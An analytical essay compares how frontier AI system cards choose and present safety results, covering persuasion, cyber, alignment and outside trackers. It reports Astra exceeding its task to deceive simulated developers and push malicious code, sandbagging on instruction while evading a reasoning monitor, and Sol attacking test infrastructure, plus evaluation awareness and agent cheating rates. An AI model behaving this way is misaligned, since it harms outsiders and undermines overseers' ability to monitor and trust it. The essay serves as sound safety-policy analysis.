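- the first four headings in the summary of Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5;
- OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the section on model safety to the capability assessments;
- the frontier safety chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from CBRN weapons to alignment.

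Each subject with its own heading, or its own result in Anthropic's summary, counts as one group, however many tests it contains. A group goes under "framework" if the provider's safety framework sets a threshold for that danger. Tests of safeguards go with the danger the safeguards are meant to prevent. If the framework sets no threshold for a danger but the EU's code of practice or California's SB 53 names it, the group goes under "law". All other groups go under "neither".

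| | Framework | Law | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **3:** chemical and biological weapons, automated research, misalignment | **3:** cyber, malicious use of agents (mostly hacking), influence campaigns | **4:** harmful requests, user wellbeing, bias and elections, prompt injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | **4:** biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement, jailbreaks | **2:** alignment, monitorability | **8:** harmful requests in chat, harmful requests to agents, users under 18, images, prompt injection, health, mental health, hallucination |
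| Gemini 4 Argon | **8:** CBRN, cyber, manipulation, misuse safeguards, loss-of-control abilities, automated research, overall loss-of-control risk, alignment | **0** | **0** |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email so that a model reading it will obey them. Monitorability is how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehaviour, often by reading its written reasoning.

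Half of the 24 groups for Opus 5.5 and Astra come under "neither", so these two providers also test for things that are not on their lists. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the High level for cyber, so alignment and monitorability could go under "framework" instead. That change would not move any of the eight groups under "neither".

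How Google divides its documents probably explains its eight out of eight better than the argument does. The Argon report covers severe risks, and Google publishes a separate model card for Argon. Google DeepMind also describes its framework as a complement to the rest of its work on responsible AI, which suggests the framework was never meant to cover everyday harms.

The "law" column also needs some caution, because the EU's code does not require providers to publish their results in a system card. The law could explain why Anthropic tests its models' ability to run influence campaigns, but not why it publishes the results.

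### How prominent the results are

In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take most people around two hours to read. Many readers will read only the summary, so a provider can publish a result that few people notice.

Anthropic presents its results in an order that follows its list of threats fairly closely. The Opus 5.5 summary begins with the dangers in the Responsible Scaling Policy and then turns to cyber. It covers influence operations later, first in the results on harmful conversations and then under agent safety. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is arranged similarly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card puts the policy's evaluations in section 2, cyber in section 3 and malicious influence campaigns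 in section 5.1.3.

OpenAI's list of Tracked Categories does not determine the order of the Astra system card. The card opens with seven points that OpenAI calls the most important things to know about the launch. The first is the Critical rating for cybersecurity, and the other six concern jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring for misalignment, the decline in monitorability, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and conversations with a high risk of harm. Biology and AI self-improvement are also Tracked Categories, and OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, but both are left until section 10, after health and hallucination. OpenAI appears to have led with what had changed since the previous model, which is sensible. However, a reader who stopped at the summary would not learn that Astra might help a novice make a biological weapon.

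Google's Argon report gives 15 pages to manipulation, 12 to CBRN weapons and 7 to cyber. Google describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory in its framework, so the extra pages may reflect how hard manipulation is to measure rather than how much it worries Google. The report covers a danger if it is on the list, but other factors determine how much space it gets.

### Persuasion before and after April 2025

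OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is close to an experiment, because the company published system cards before and after the change. It rated persuasion risk "medium" for GPT-4o in August 2024, o1 that December and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI published the new framework on 15 April 2025. The next day it published its card for o3 and o4-mini, which assessed the three remaining Tracked Categories and had no rating for persuasion.

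More than a year later, the Astra card has the same three categories. Persuasion has no heading in its sections on model safety, robustness, health, hallucination, alignment or monitorability either. So OpenAI dropped the persuasion ratings along with the category and did not move them to another part of the card.

Google, by contrast, added a threat to its list. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, and two months later Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among the domains the framework covered. Google DeepMind (2026) says it used its manipulation evaluations as the foundation for testing Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's list also includes manipulation, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it.

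Anthropic is the exception, because its policy has no threshold for manipulation but the company still measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better at this than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. OpenAI could also have kept its persuasion tests without a threshold, so removing the persuasion category does not fully explain why it stopped reporting the results.

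OpenAI may have already decided that persuasion was better handled after release, and changed both the framework and the tests for that reason. The framework would then reflect that decision rather than explain why the results are missing. Putting persuasion back on the framework's list should be enough to bring the results back if the list determines what OpenAI tests. But if OpenAI's priorities determine both, the company might restore the category and run only a token test.

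The Astra card does report a related ability, under alignment. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra went beyond its assigned targets and attacked makers of open-source software. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers, and earning their trust with useful contributions before trying to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

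Most people would call deceiving developers to gain their trust manipulation. But the test checked whether Astra would stay within its task, and the other characters were simulated. It doesn't show how easily Astra could deceive a real developer, which a persuasion test might have measured.

### Could an unlisted result have stopped a release?

A provider can publish a result without letting it affect any decision. One can judge whether the results outside the frameworks' thresholds mattered by asking whether a bad enough score would have led the provider to withhold the model.

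| Result | Published rule that could have stopped release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, cyber | No threshold in the policy | Matched or beat Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic widened its margin against jailbreaks |
| Opus 5.5, influence campaigns | No threshold in the policy | More capable than Opus 5 |
| Astra, health | None given with the results | Improved |
| Astra, hallucination | A general promise from 2025, with no figure | Improved |
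| Astra, alignment | Tests that can block use inside OpenAI, described without a pass mark | Improved |
| Astra, monitorability | A limit on further decline, with no figure | Got worse |

Anthropic's cyber results affected the terms on which it released Opus 5.5, although no threshold in its policy required this. Because of what the model could do, Anthropic temporarily made its filters more cautious, even though they were already blocking too many harmless requests.

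Results on influence operations and malicious requests appear to have mattered less. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about influence operations and surveillance less safely than Opus 5. In Anthropic's tests of agents, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, though Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic published these results and released the model. Much worse results might have stopped the release, but outsiders cannot tell how much worse they would have had to be.

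After withdrawing an update in the spring of 2025 that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. The Astra card includes no such promise for health. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks for clinicians, up from its predecessor's 60.5. If the score had instead fallen to 50, OpenAI might have delayed the model to fix it, but no rule given with the results would have required a delay.

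Threats that a framework doesn't list can still affect the decision, and alignment is the best example. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for misalignment, but OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of Astra models, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff could have them as coding agents. OpenAI also relied on its alignment results when it decided to release Astra despite the decline in monitorability.

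OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

This also weakens the conclusions about listed threats. OpenAI placed Astra below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but a model that was hiding its ability could get the same rating. OpenAI had to tell Astra to cheat, so the experiment is evidence of what the model can do rather than what it usually does. The rating is probably right, but confidence in it now depends partly on evidence that Astra is honest, and the framework sets no threshold for honesty.

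OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no number or test for that limit, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the next model has crossed it.

The chosen threats therefore explain a system card's verdicts better than they explain which results it includes, and they explain Anthropic's reporting better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's main conclusions in the Opus 5.5 card cover the threats in its policy, and its verdict on misalignment refers back to the August risk report, which lists eight pathways. In July, Anthropic had assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. OpenAI based its capability ratings on its listed threats, but its decision to release Astra also relied on tests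 the list did not require.

### Other reasons why results appear or go missing

Some of the newer tests are better explained by incidents than by any list of threats. OpenAI was still revising its framework when, after the security incident involving Hugging Face, it took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and deliberately added an easier way for a model to get the answer, which was to attack part of the test's own infrastructure. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and solved the real problem 1.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also mentions new alignment tests based on real incidents.

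**Outside testers** add results that the provider might not have looked for. OpenAI's bait test found no attacks by Astra, but a different test by the UK institute found the 60 runs in which Astra targeted outsiders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI published the institute's and Apollo's findings in its own card. They raise doubts about its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, though neither disproves it.

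Providers can also drop a test because models have become too good at it. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models pass nearly all of them. It is also retiring two tests of biological design, which it reported one last time, and replacing them with three that it considers more relevant to the threat. When a score is missing, readers may not be able to tell whether the provider has retired the test or stopped considering the danger. OpenAI made this clear by naming the tests it was dropping and giving its reasons.

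Because of secrecy, a system card may reveal little about a test's results, even when the provider had listed the danger and tested for it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google described tests of Gemini 3 Pro from which Google had learned a lot, then left out the results. Anthropic's 150-page card did the same in several places.

**Commercial interest** is harder to assess. OpenAI introduces its health results by saying that chatbots can help people understand their health, and reports that Astra has its highest score yet on the test for clinicians. These results are useful safety information, and they also help sell the product. But a company that only wanted to sell its model would be unlikely to report that the model had become harder to monitor, or that it refused malicious requests less often than the company's other models. If candour also counts as good for business,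 then commercial interest could explain anything a card reports.

Public pressure has influenced whether providers publish a card at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke promises the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit. Google later published a card that an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Fortune. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

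The 2023 promises also help explain the "neither" column. Under them, reports on new models were to cover effects such as bias, as well as the results of adversarial testing. None of the companies had a safety framework yet, so some of what the cards cover today probably comes from an older, broader idea of safety.

### What an outside tracker finds

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, is a public record of safety tests on many companies' models. By early December 2026 it had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan sorts its measurements into nine areas and counts four as catastrophic: chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are security, data protection, harmful content, bias, and the way AI interacts with people.

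Here are some of its results from November:

| | Chance of a chemical-weapons jailbreak in one attempt | Same, biological weapons | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan runs the same benchmarks on each company's models, so readers can compare these numbers across companies, which they can seldom do with the numbers in system cards. In its November contest, people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent.

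The tracker also covers models that have no card of their own. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index whose latest entry is dated 5 November, lists Argon but no other model in the main Gemini 4 series. By 18 November Gray Swan had published results for three others in the series, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and scored 17.0 per cent for sycophancy and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns, which are ways of steering people against their own interests. Google told Fortune in 2025 that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family, so it may consider the Argon report sufficient for all four models. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the models are, and Hydrogen's cheating rate was more than twice Neon's.

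Dark patterns and sycophancy are milder than the mass manipulation in Google's framework but related to it. A model that nudged millions of users slightly in the wrong direction would not reach a threshold for severe harm, but a general tracker might detect it.

Gray Swan has limitations too. It keeps its questions private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality. Many of its benchmarks measure whether safeguards hold or how agents behave, rather than how much damage a model could help someone do, so they can't replace a test of whether a novice could make a weapon. Gray Swan also works with the companies it measures. For example, the Astra card includes a Gray Swan prompt-injection test in which attackers with 15 tries per scenario succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a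 reason to want more than one tracker, though it doesn't make Gray Swan's unreliable.

### Why cards are hard to compare, and what STREAM asks for

Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful evidence on each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card, and ran into several problems. Companies run different tests, and even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning. Scores on older tests are clustered near the maximum. Harder replacements separate the models again but prevent comparison with earlier models. Some system cards report dozens of measurements and others only a handful.

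Even a single run can give different scores depending on how refusals are counted. Astra got 55.8 per cent on the 322 virology questions that OpenAI used, or 63.1 per cent if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI prefers to count them as correct, because a model that refuses a question about viruses may well be able to answer it. If another company reported 60 per cent without saying how it had treated refusals, readers could not tell which model was better at virology.

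STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is meant to make such details routine. It applies first to tests of chemical and biological ability. A provider following it would explain what each test measures, why that matters to the threat, how the test works and how testers drew out the model's ability. The provider would also report how people did on the same test and explain how the results led to its conclusion. This would make comparisons easier and a poor link between threat and test easier to spot. But STREAM applies only to tests that a provider has chosen to report, so a card could meet the standard in full and still leave out a threat such as persuasion.

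OpenAI's biology section already supplies much of this, and shows why the details matter. One of the four tests for the High threshold has 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the mark for concern is 80 per cent, or 48 correct answers. Astra's score was equivalent to 38 correct answers, but counting its refusals as correct raised it to 54. With that adjustment, Astra was over the mark on three of the four tests, rather than two at most, and OpenAI treated it as High.

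OpenAI took the cautious option here, and it published both scores, so readers can repeat the calculation. But they can't tell whether two tests over the mark would have led to the same rating, because OpenAI describes its marks as indicative and gives no rule for combining the four results. It also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.
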